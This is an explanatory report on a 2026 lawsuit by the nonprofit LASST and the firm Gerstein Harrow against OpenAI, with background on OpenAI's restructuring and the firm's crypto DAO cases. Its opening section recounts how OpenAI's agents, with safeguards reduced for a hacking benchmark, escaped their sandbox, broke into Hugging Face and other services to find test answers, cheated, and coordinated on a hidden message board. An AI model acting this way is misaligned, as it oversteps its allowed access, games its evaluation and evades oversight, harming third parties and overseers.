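# Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Gerstein Harrow: Their Litigation Against OpenAI

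## The Hugging Face hack, the parties and the legal terms

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a US legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST is representing itself alongside Gerstein Harrow, a small private law firm. LASST accuses OpenAI of unlawful and unfair business practices because OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July, and asks the court to bar OpenAI from causing such break-ins in future. LASST's central argument is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

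An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks of many steps by itself. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent can take an assignment, search the web, and write and run programs until it finishes or gives up. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a later suit against OpenAI and four other developers, uses the definition in OpenAI's own guide to building agents, which describes a system that can "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf." The September suit is roughly about whether OpenAI's agents, which did a good deal independently in July, did it on OpenAI's behalf.

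### The hack

The hack grew out of a test in which OpenAI measured how well several of its models could hack, using a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) called ExploitGym. Each task requires an agent to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's public models refuse much work of this kind, and separate filters block more of it. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had reduced the refusals and left the filters off for the test to estimate the most that the models could do. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access.

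Agents found and used previously unknown flaws in the software around the sandbox to escape it, reached the internet, and began to look for the answers to the test. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts a lot of AI testing material, might have the answers, and they broke in to get them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's fuller account of 26 August, explains why the agents went so far. Some ExploitGym tasks may have no known solution. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident, and agents stuck on those tasks seldom gave up. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they improvised a message board where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. Of the tasks they discussed there during the hack, 93% were among the unsolved 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the right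 answer by cheating, but they had read about the benchmark online and concluded that the grading would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grading did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

According to OpenAI's August timeline, agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, on 9 July and later used it as a base. They got into Hugging Face's own servers on Saturday 11 July and spread through several groups of servers the next day. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, used Hugging Face's technical report to date the whole attack from 9 to 13 July. California, which has brought its own suit, says the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. Much of the difference depends on whether the preparations are counted or only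 the time after the agents entered Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own.

### What the two companies have published

When Hugging Face wrote its 16 July notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not yet know who had attacked it. It knew that an autonomous agent system had run the entire intrusion, but not which AI model powered that system. It had found unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, the passwords and keys that its services use, but no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

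Hugging Face's own AI tools had flagged the intrusion, and it used AI again to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack material because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. According to Forlini's summary of the company's later technical report, most of the agents' actions failed, and the agents issued destructive commands to the cloud service only in a mode that simulates the result, which limited the damage but did not make the entry authorized.

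OpenAI's first statement attributed the hack to a combination of models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI wrote that the models had gone "to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal." A week later, it added that the unreleased model was a research prototype that was never intended for the public and had since been deactivated. It also reported that the models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. The August account attributes most of the hack to the prototype and a smaller part to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which reproduced one of the break-in methods and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

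Most of what the public knows about the hack comes from OpenAI, which caused it, and Hugging Face, the victim. Outside organizations have done some checking. The security firm CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on its investigation, and METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, examined the models' behavior and published their own report.

The accounts are hardest to reconcile on who noticed what. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally." According to the August timeline, an internal alert went off on 19 July, but OpenAI's investigators did not connect the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July, after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and disclosed it publicly. OpenAI also acknowledges earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet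 against the rules, and on 4 July heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. The security staff who dealt with the outage fixed several weaknesses, and the hacking tests resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know of the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. This history matters to the suit because LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness," as quoted by Lotz.

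Outside experts disagreed from the start about how to describe the attack. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that talk of a rogue AI shifts some of the blame away from OpenAI, where people had chosen to turn off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, called the attack almost entirely self-directed and pointed to the choice of Hugging Face as a target, which no person seems to have made.

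These two descriptions are compatible. People at OpenAI chose the test, the reduced safeguards and the sandbox, and the agents chose the victim and how to get in. At least one agent's reasoning, which OpenAI later published from its logs, described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized." How the law should treat harm that results from both sets of choices is much less settled, although a California statute in force since January 2026 bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

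### Hugging Face and the two OpenAI defendants

Hugging Face, based in New York, runs a website where developers publish, find and build on AI models and datasets. Much of it is open, meaning anyone may download and modify it. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had 18 million users in early September, when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.9 billion.

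Hugging Face, whose computers the agents broke into, is not a party to the September suit over the hack. Another organization is suing, and much of the legal difficulty follows from that. Hugging Face's public dealings with OpenAI after the hack were friendly. The two companies investigated together, and OpenAI's statement of 21 July ends with a quotation from Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who says he is grateful for the collaboration.

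Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) lists two defendants, OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. People commonly call both "OpenAI". OpenAI Group PBC is the business that develops the models and sells access to them. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit along with shareholders' financial interests. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls the business. The Florida Attorney General, who is suing the same two entities over other matters, identifies both as Delaware corporations and notes that the Foundation used to be called OpenAI, Inc. A court order binds the parties to a case, so by naming both, LASST seeks an order that would bind the company that runs the tests and the nonprofit that controls it.

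### The legal terms

The September suit is a civil case. In a criminal prosecution, the government charges someone with a crime and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can bring prison or a fine. In a civil suit, one party asks a court for a remedy against another and usually has to show only that its version of the facts is more likely than not. LASST cannot prosecute anyone. It relies on a hacking statute from California's Penal Code as a standard of lawful conduct that OpenAI allegedly failed to meet, and a win for LASST would not give anyone a criminal record. Governments can also bring civil suits. The California Attorney General filed one against the same two OpenAI entities over the same hack, titled *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The civil penalties in the title are sums of money that a court can impose without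 a conviction.

A complaint is the document that opens a civil suit. It names the defendants, sets out what the plaintiff says they did and which laws it says they broke, and states what the plaintiff wants from the court. Its factual statements are allegations, which become findings only if a judge or jury weighs the evidence and accepts them. The California Attorney General pleads the facts of the hack "based on information and belief," which means that the plaintiff has reason to think them true but does not know them first-hand.

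The distinction matters because the same complaint conflicts with OpenAI's August account of who notified whom. In the complaint, the California Attorney General writes that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of its loss of control only "after it was informed of the cyberattack by Hugging Face." According to the August account, OpenAI had its own alert and then notified Hugging Face. No court has yet established either version.

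OpenAI has published some of the facts itself, including that its models got into Hugging Face's systems and that it had reduced their safeguards, so these will need little proof. Others are so far only allegations. LASST alleges that roughly 700 agents took part, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI acted knowingly, which OpenAI has much more reason to contest than the number of agents.

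An early win for LASST would not settle such points either. In California, a defendant can respond to a complaint with a demurrer, an objection that the suit fails in law even if every fact alleged in it is true. Because the judge assumes those facts are true when ruling on a demurrer, a plaintiff whose case is allowed to continue has shown that its legal theory might work but has not proved what happened.

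LASST wants the case to end in an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A party that disobeys an injunction can be punished for contempt of court. Judges can issue one after a trial, or provisionally to prevent harm while a case is pending. The day before LASST sued, Florida's Attorney General had asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. LASST's request is narrower. It would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorization, and from unlawful or unfair business practices. Tyler Whitmer, the litigator who founded LASST, expressed hope to Lotz that such an order would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop their systems.

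LASST must first show that it may sue, which involves two requirements. The first is a private right of action, meaning that the law allows people outside government to sue over a breach of it. Many laws leave enforcement to public officials alone. The second is standing, which usually requires the plaintiff to have suffered an injury of its own. Hugging Face would have had little trouble with either, since California's hacking statute lets the owner of a computer or data sue over losses from a break-in. LASST owned nothing that the agents touched, but it claims that the hack injured it by forcing it to divert work and resources to its response.

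## LASST from its founding in 2024 to the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring

Tyler Whitmer founded LASST in 2024, two years before the hack that LASST says diverted its work and resources. He had more than 15 years of experience in commercial litigation, according to AIWI's *LASST*, a guide for AI insiders who need legal help, and had been a partner for many years at the trial firm Quinn Emanuel. Commercial litigators spend much of their time on contracts, shareholdings and directors' duties, and these subjects also came up in LASST's first long dispute with OpenAI, over who would control the company and for whose benefit.

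### LASST's work, staff and money

On its donation page, LASST describes its mission as "using legal advocacy to make advances in science and technology safer." It focuses on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology. Its early work included bringing together virologists, epidemiologists and public health experts to file amicus briefs (submissions from people who are not parties to a case) in litigation over the origins of COVID-19, in the hope of deterring dangerous research on pathogens.

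LASST follows other people's AI cases, looking for rulings that a brief might influence or that could help a later suit. It cites *Mobley v. Workday* as an example, which it reads as a ruling on when a company is liable for the actions of AI agents it deploys. The September suit raises a similar question about OpenAI's agents. LASST also files public records requests to gather facts for possible suits.

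At least two other lawyers have worked on these campaigns. Vivian Dong signed LASST's later statement on OpenAI alongside Whitmer. Ben Rashkovich, LASST's senior counsel, was previously a staff attorney in the Technology Enforcement Division of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Tech Policy Press' *Ben Rashkovich*. The federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which the FTC enforces, resembles the California law LASST now invokes against OpenAI.

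LASST is a tax-exempt charity in New York. Its best documented income comes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which evaluates applications from nonprofits and recommends grants to wealthy donors. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)* records a 2025 recommendation of $150,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, including $50,000 in matching funds. For 2026, the fund lists $459,000 from Tallinn, including $172,000 in matching funds, and apparently $553,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The 2026 total is just over $1 million, nearly seven times the 2025 figure.

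These are recommendations, which may differ from what LASST received. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* warned that some recommendations might never become grants. The 2026 money is for general support, so LASST could spend it on litigation or anything else within its mission.

### The whistleblower fund

LASST also runs the AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund, which helps people pay the legal costs of reporting safety problems with AI systems. According to AIWI, current and former employees, contractors and other insiders can apply, and so can people who support a whistleblower, such as journalists and relatives. Applicants can apply before, during or after a disclosure, but the legal issues and expenses must be in the US. Whistleblowers do not have to show financial need, but the fund considers need when a supporter applies.

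The grants can pay for:

- lawyers' fees and court costs, before and after a disclosure
- advice on how to go public or report to the authorities
- responses to subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony)
- defense against retaliation, and claims over it
- technical experts whose work supports the legal case
- lawsuits that aim to change more than the whistleblower's own situation

The fund prefers to reimburse expenses, but it can pay in advance if necessary. It does not pay for living expenses, personal security, mental health care, career changes or public relations. A whistleblower who loses a job could therefore get help with a retaliation claim but not with rent while the claim is pending.

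Applicants can also get free advice from the fund's attorneys. The advice is privileged, which generally means that an opponent in court cannot force the client or the lawyer to reveal it. That matters to an employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement and does not know what it allows. AIWI tells people without a lawyer to write from a new encrypted email account, never from a work device, and to leave anything confidential out of the first message. The fund supports only lawful whistleblowing in good faith, so it will not help someone who got information by hacking.

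AIWI notes that whistleblower funds for AI insiders may reject any case and decide how much to give. LASST's fund may also no longer be open. Civic Tech Field Guide's entry *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, last modified in April 2026, marks it "Inactive," but AIWI gives instructions for contacting it.

### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

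OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations but decided in 2019 that it needed far more. It set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors, and gave the nonprofit direct control of it. Investors could earn profits up to a cap, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. The nonprofit would also govern AGI if OpenAI ever built it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in May 2023 that this unusual structure "ensures it remains focused on" its long-term mission.

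In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it wanted to replace this arrangement with one in which a public benefit corporation would run the whole business. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and hire staff to pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued in court that its existing structure made it harder to attract investors and employees, because competitors could offer ordinary shares. Investors had also made some of their money conditional on a simpler structure. According to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, investors had reportedly balked at nonprofit control after the board briefly fired Altman in November 2023.

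LASST entered the dispute through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. LASST says it helped write an amicus brief in that case for Encode, an AI policy nonprofit. The brief treated the restructuring as a question of public safety, and LASST says it prompted wider opposition.

LASST also investigated Musk's own company, xAI, and found from corporate filings that it was no longer a public benefit corporation, despite what xAI had told the public and at least one court. LASST concluded that this corporate form, which OpenAI was proposing to rely on, was not a robust way to ensure that AI systems are safe.

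### The open letter and its argument

In spring 2025, LASST helped organize a coalition called Not For Private Gain. Its open letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), asked the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it holds its charitable assets, to stop the restructuring. The coalition sent them the letter on 17 April and, according to NBC DFW, delivered a copy to OpenAI's board the following Tuesday.

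Fortune counted more than 30 experts who signed the letter, including nine former OpenAI employees. Other signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face. Whitmer signed for LASST. His name is fourth, after Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, and two members of Encode, and before the professors. Whitmer, Hedley and Nathan Calvin, one of the Encode members, also signed the coalition's later assessment of the outcome.

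The coalition based its argument on charity law, which allows the people who run a charity to use its assets only for the purpose for which it received them. The coalition argued that OpenAI's purpose was to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, and that building AGI was only one possible way to do that. In support, it quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

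The coalition next relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case. The court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect its assets. An action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to the purpose is beyond the charity's legal powers. The coalition argued that giving up control of OpenAI's business would pose such a threat, because control let the nonprofit put safety ahead of profit.

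The coalition argued that a high price would not solve the problem, because the nonprofit could not use the money to buy comparable influence over AGI, and OpenAI was not even proposing to spend it on making AGI safe. The coalition compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. It also pointed out that OpenAI had described the deal as an exchange of the nonprofit's existing financial interest for shares. If so, the nonprofit might receive nothing for giving up control.

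The coalition's other argument was about enforcement. The public is the beneficiary of OpenAI's charity, and the attorneys general can sue on its behalf if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duty. In a public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue over how the directors weigh the public benefit against profit. The coalition thought most shareholders with an incentive to sue would want more profit.

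OpenAI's best reply was that if the nonprofit needs hundreds of billions of dollars to have any influence over AGI, looser control over a leading company may serve its mission better than full control over one that has fallen behind. The coalition answered that this assumes humanity is better off if OpenAI gets to AGI before its competitors, and that OpenAI's record gave little reason to think so. It cited reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a release date and had broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team. It also cited OpenAI's charter, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and to help that project instead.

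I find the coalition's point about purpose stronger than its prediction about consequences.

OpenAI's founding documents state its purpose plainly, but nobody could show in 2025 whether OpenAI would do more good with tighter control or with more capital. The coalition conceded that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly, but argued that OpenAI had promised to meet a higher standard and had benefited from that promise.

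The letter mainly asked the attorneys general to put 13 questions to OpenAI and to keep the nonprofit in control. One question was who would "have recourse" if the new company did something clearly harmful to humanity. The coalition wanted the nonprofit to control AGI and investors' profits to be capped. It also wanted a board with its own staff and budget, and with a majority of members who had no personal financial interest in the business.

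### OpenAI's second plan

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. LASST says its work helped bring this about. At the time, the coalition told the attorneys general in its second letter that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" but that OpenAI had given too little detail (Not For Private Gain, 2025).

Whitmer explained the problem in 80,000 Hours' *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*, an interview recorded on 13 May. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit managed the business directly and could stop it from releasing an unsafe model. Under the new plan, "control" might mean only that the nonprofit elected the directors of a public benefit corporation and hoped they would stop the release.

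Replacing those directors might not help either. Any new director, even one who believed strongly in the mission, would have the same legal duty to balance it against shareholders' interests. The attorneys general would also lose much of their influence over the business, because their special powers apply to charities. Shareholders were unlikely to enforce the mission themselves. Whitmer noted that no reported case showed a shareholder successfully suing to enforce a company's public benefit in the decade or so since Delaware created this type of company.

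The coalition proposed writing the existing safeguards into the new company's certificate of incorporation, the public document that sets its basic rules. Whitmer wanted the mission to have "primacy" over profit, and he wanted someone to have real power to enforce it. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the agreement that set out the nonprofit's existing rights, because the public could not otherwise tell what might be lost.

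### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

Meanwhile, OpenAI was fighting Musk in court. In counterclaims filed on 9 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) accused him of a "relentless" campaign to take down the company through press attacks, harassing legal claims and "a sham bid for OpenAI's assets." OpenAI then used subpoenas in that case to demand information from nonprofits that had criticized it.

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, an October 2025 report, lists LASST among at least seven nonprofits that had disclosed receiving subpoenas from OpenAI. The others include Encode, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI’s Subpoenas Draw Backlash From Nonprofits in Musk Lawsuit*, the subpoenas that reporters reviewed asked for information about donors and for all communications mentioning Musk, Meta or its chief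 executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

According to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), the nonprofits told reporters that the demands were far too broad and looked like intimidation. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had signed the open letter with Whitmer, says in an account quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15* that OpenAI sent a sheriff's deputy to his home with a demand for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then supporting SB 53, a California bill to regulate AI developers. Encode objected to the subpoena, and Calvin says that Musk neither funded the group nor had any contact with it.

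Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied the allegations. The Decoder reported that he said Encode had become part of the wider case by siding with Musk early in the lawsuit. According to Particle.news, Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether its newly active critics had coordinated with Musk and who had paid for their campaigns.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk, because evidence that he had secretly paid for opposition to its restructuring would have supported its counterclaims. That does much less to explain a demand for an advocate's messages to legislators about a separate bill.

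Little public evidence supports the suspicion that LASST was linked to Musk. Its grants on record come from Tallinn and Moskovitz, and it had published an embarrassing finding about Musk's company. However, those grants do not account for all of LASST's income, and LASST was closer to the lawsuit than most of the other recipients. Particle.news describes six of the seven groups as uninvolved in the case and says the seventh had only filed a supporting brief, which LASST had helped to write.

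### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. After a review of more than a year, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a formal statement that she did not object. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI the day before. Together, the documents set 20 conditions.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which Whitmer and Dong signed for LASST, compares the result with OpenAI's original plan. The table compares both with what the coalition had asked for in April.

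| The coalition's request | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit control of the business | No | Approval of safety and security decisions; sole power to appoint the company's directors and a shared power to remove them |
| Enforcement by the attorneys general | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 conditions |
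| Board majority without personal interests in the business | No requirement | Independent majority, but the company's board judges who is independent |
| Capped profits for investors, with the excess for the nonprofit | No | No cap; a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares |
| Commitment to stop competing and assist a safer project | Not by default | Yes, as part of OpenAI's charter |
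| AGI in the nonprofit's hands | No | No |

The most important gain is that, on safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders." This rule is in the certificate of incorporation, where the coalition had wanted it. It does not cover other areas where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

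The nonprofit exercises its power over safety through a Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require changes to a model, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems." It also oversees safety practices during development, so its authority seems to cover dangerous internal tests such as the one behind the Hugging Face hack. A September 2024 board document, which OpenAI had not published, describes the committee's powers more fully.

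The nonprofit's power to appoint the company's directors is weaker than it looks because the two organizations' boards were almost identical. In October 2025, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who chairs the safety committee, was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general required a second such director within a year. The other directors serve on both boards, so they have to remember which organization they are acting for and, if necessary, overrule on the nonprofit's behalf a decision they made for the company.

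Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Whitmer did not consider this a major threat. The nonprofit holds 26% of the common shares, so if it opposed a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for it.

The attorneys general can meet members of the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior company executives every quarter. OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of any transaction that would reduce the nonprofit's rights. It must also report publicly on its mission every year, whereas Delaware normally requires public benefit corporations to report only to shareholders, every other year.

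The financial result is harder to judge. The nonprofit's stake is larger than the roughly $30 billion the press reported in January 2025. The nonprofit will also receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI did not disclose how many. Since OpenAI had also never disclosed the details of the old profit caps, outsiders could not compare what the nonprofit gained with what it gave up. The coalition worried that the tenfold target would give the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when caution would be better for the public.

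### Where Whitmer saw gain and loss

In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview recorded a week after the restructuring, Whitmer called the deal clearly better than the December 2024 plan. He found it harder to call it an improvement on the 2019 structure, and he described it as "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been."

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, read out a listener's argument that the old structure had been better only on paper, because OpenAI had behaved like an ordinary technology company for years and the nonprofit had not really controlled it. The listener suggested that narrower powers might therefore protect the public better if people took them seriously. Whitmer thought this was reasonable. He said that a year earlier it had been unclear whether the attorneys general were regulating OpenAI as a charity at all, and that they now had specific terms to enforce.

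He was more critical of the changes concerning AGI. Under the old arrangement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and the nonprofit would have decided how to use it. After the restructuring, the company could sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft would keep its rights until 2032. The coalition called this "a poignant loss" because the founders had set up OpenAI to prevent a business that answers to investors from controlling AGI.

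This matters more if AGI quickly gives its owner enormous wealth and power, because the nonprofit will have given up its most valuable right. It matters less if AGI spreads gradually through the economy as a useful product, since customers may then get most of the benefit whoever owns it. Whitmer thought the first possibility likely enough that the loss "stings."

He also doubted whether the safety committee would use its authority. It had four members, all part-time volunteers, and blocking a major release could cost the company and its investors billions of dollars. Whitmer thought the members were a reasonable choice, but said that leaving them to do the work without dedicated staff would be "a big failure mode."

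The contribution of LASST and its allies to the result is difficult to determine. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) attributes OpenAI's change of course to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Jennings had also filed her own brief in the Musk case around the time of OpenAI's first announcement, so she was already paying attention before the open letter.

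Whitmer accepted that nobody would ever know how much the coalition had influenced the outcome. He thought it had helped by explaining the AI context to officials who had many other cases, and by showing them that they had public support. As a small sign of influence, he mentioned that one of the agreements used the word "primacy," which is not a standard legal term but appears in the coalition's letters. The new certificate of incorporation is better evidence, since it puts the mission first on safety in much the way the coalition had proposed in May. Even so, the attorneys general could have reached the same solution without the coalition's help.

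### Watching the new structure

The coalition published five signs by which to judge OpenAI over the following year. It wanted directors to take their separate duties seriously, a new independent director with relevant expertise appointed by the nonprofit, an independent chief executive for the nonprofit, a proper staff for the safety committee, and more openness. It asked OpenAI to publish the terms of the nonprofit's right to extra shares, the document describing the safety committee's powers, and any plan for carrying out the promise to stop competing and assist another project.

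Whitmer promised that LASST would go through each of OpenAI's public reports on its mission "with a fine-toothed comb" and take any failings to the attorneys general and the public. LASST itself could do little more under the agreements. The attorneys general could sue OpenAI for breaking them, and shareholders with at least 2% of the company could try to sue on its behalf if the directors put profit ahead of safety. Whitmer thought the new certificate improved the shareholders' chances. When LASST sued OpenAI less than 11 months later, it relied on California's business and computer crime laws instead.

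## Gerstein Harrow and its earlier test cases

LASST's partner in that lawsuit, Gerstein Harrow, was better known for suing cryptocurrency businesses. People who had built or funded crypto software often argued that nobody was in charge of it, and Gerstein Harrow used much older laws to try to hold them responsible.

### The founders

Charlie Gerstein and Jason Harrow came to crypto from civil rights and constitutional law. Gerstein had worked at Civil Rights Corps, a nonprofit, where he founded a program on public defense. He brought a class action over Houston's practice of jailing people for more than 48 hours without a judge's finding of probable cause, which settled for $1.175 million, according to Gerstein Harrow's *Charlie Gerstein*. His challenge to money bail in Las Vegas led the Nevada Supreme Court to invalidate bail practices across the state. He also represented defense lawyers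 who alleged that officials had retaliated against them. One sued a Texas judge over being removed from a list of court-appointed lawyers. Take Care's *Charlie Gerstein* describes that case as the first of its kind.

Harrow had been a lawyer for New York State and then chief counsel of Equal Citizens, a nonprofit that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig founded to improve American democracy. In 2020 he argued before the US Supreme Court for a presidential elector whom Colorado had removed for trying to vote against the state's result. The court unanimously ruled against his client, as Harvard Law School's *Does recent Supreme Court ruling suggest the Electoral College is good for nothing* reported. One of his New York cases was closer to the firm's later work. According to Gerstein Harrow's *Jason Harrow*, it secured the state's power to enforce its interest-rate limits against online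 businesses operating from tribal land outside New York.

The two men also hosted a podcast about lawsuits involving Donald Trump, which ran for almost four years until January 2021, according to Take Care's *Jason Harrow*. Their biographies don't say when or why they founded the firm. Harrow was still at Equal Citizens when he argued the Colorado case, and the earliest of the firm's three best-known crypto suits dates from October 2021, so they probably founded it between those two cases.

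The firm has kept up its civil rights practice. Gerstein Harrow's *Civil Rights and Independent Defense* mentions that the firm restored access to a courthouse for a defense advocate in Victoria, Texas, and sued on behalf of the former head of Oregon's public defense system over his firing. *Our Work* lists crypto and appeals as the firm's other two practices and does not list AI. The firm seems to have brought no case against OpenAI or any other AI company before the September suit.

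### How partnership law reaches a group without leaders

Cryptocurrencies are digital assets that a network of computers tracks on a shared public record called a blockchain. People hold them in units called tokens. Programs on a blockchain, often called protocols, let people lend, borrow and trade tokens without a bank. The developers of a protocol sometimes hand control of it to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group in which holders of a particular token vote on what to do with the protocol. A DAO often has no registered company or chief executive, so customers who lose money may not know whom to sue.

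*Crypto Consumer Protection* presents what Gerstein Harrow calls its central insight, that "there frequently are people responsible for crypto losses." The firm argues that a handful of founders and large investors usually control a supposedly decentralized business. It searches online records to find them and uses partnership law to make them pay.

Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership." Each partner is personally liable for all the partnership's debts, so a victim can demand the full amount from any one of them. Business owners normally avoid this by registering a corporation or a limited liability company, which puts only the company's assets at risk. Many DAOs never registered a legal entity. Their lack of formal structure made them hard to sue, but it could also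 make their members personally liable.

### The theft from bZx

The firm tested this theory in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California. The bZx protocol let people lend cryptocurrency and trade with borrowed funds. In November 2021, a hacker emailed one of its developers a Word document containing malware. The hacker used it to get the private keys (in effect, passwords) that controlled users' funds on two of the three blockchains where bZx operated, and stole about $55 million.

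Nineteen users sued in May 2022. They had lost between $800 and $450,000 each, and $1.7 million in total. They accused bZx of negligence because it had told users not to worry about hackers, had already lost about $9 million to three attacks in 2020, and still let one developer's keys open everyone's accounts. The DAO had approved a compensation plan, but the plaintiffs alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years.

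Three months before the theft, the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, had transferred control of bZx from their own company to the DAO. Kistner explained the advantage on a public call, saying that if regulators asked bZx to comply with their rules, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community."

In March 2023, Judge Larry Burns let the main claim continue. He considered whether the token holders helped to manage the business, shared its profits and losses, and had contributed to it. The holders could propose and vote on decisions, including payments to themselves from the DAO's treasury, similar to corporate dividends. Findings by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator, suggested that some had obtained their tokens by investing.

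The defendants objected that the votes covered only a narrow range of matters and that nobody had agreed to share losses. Burns replied that a partner does not need to control the whole business, and that an agreement to share profits normally implies an agreement to share losses.

Kitco's *Crypto collective token holders must face users' claims under California law* (2023) reported the defense lawyers' broader warning that the theory would be a "radical expansion and alteration" of settled partnership law. Burns was not persuaded. The founders had chosen not to register a company with limited liability, and the CFTC had found that they wanted the DAO to put bZx beyond regulators' reach. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* noted how critical the judge was of Kistner's remarks. He might have been more sympathetic to a DAO whose founders had been more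 discreet.

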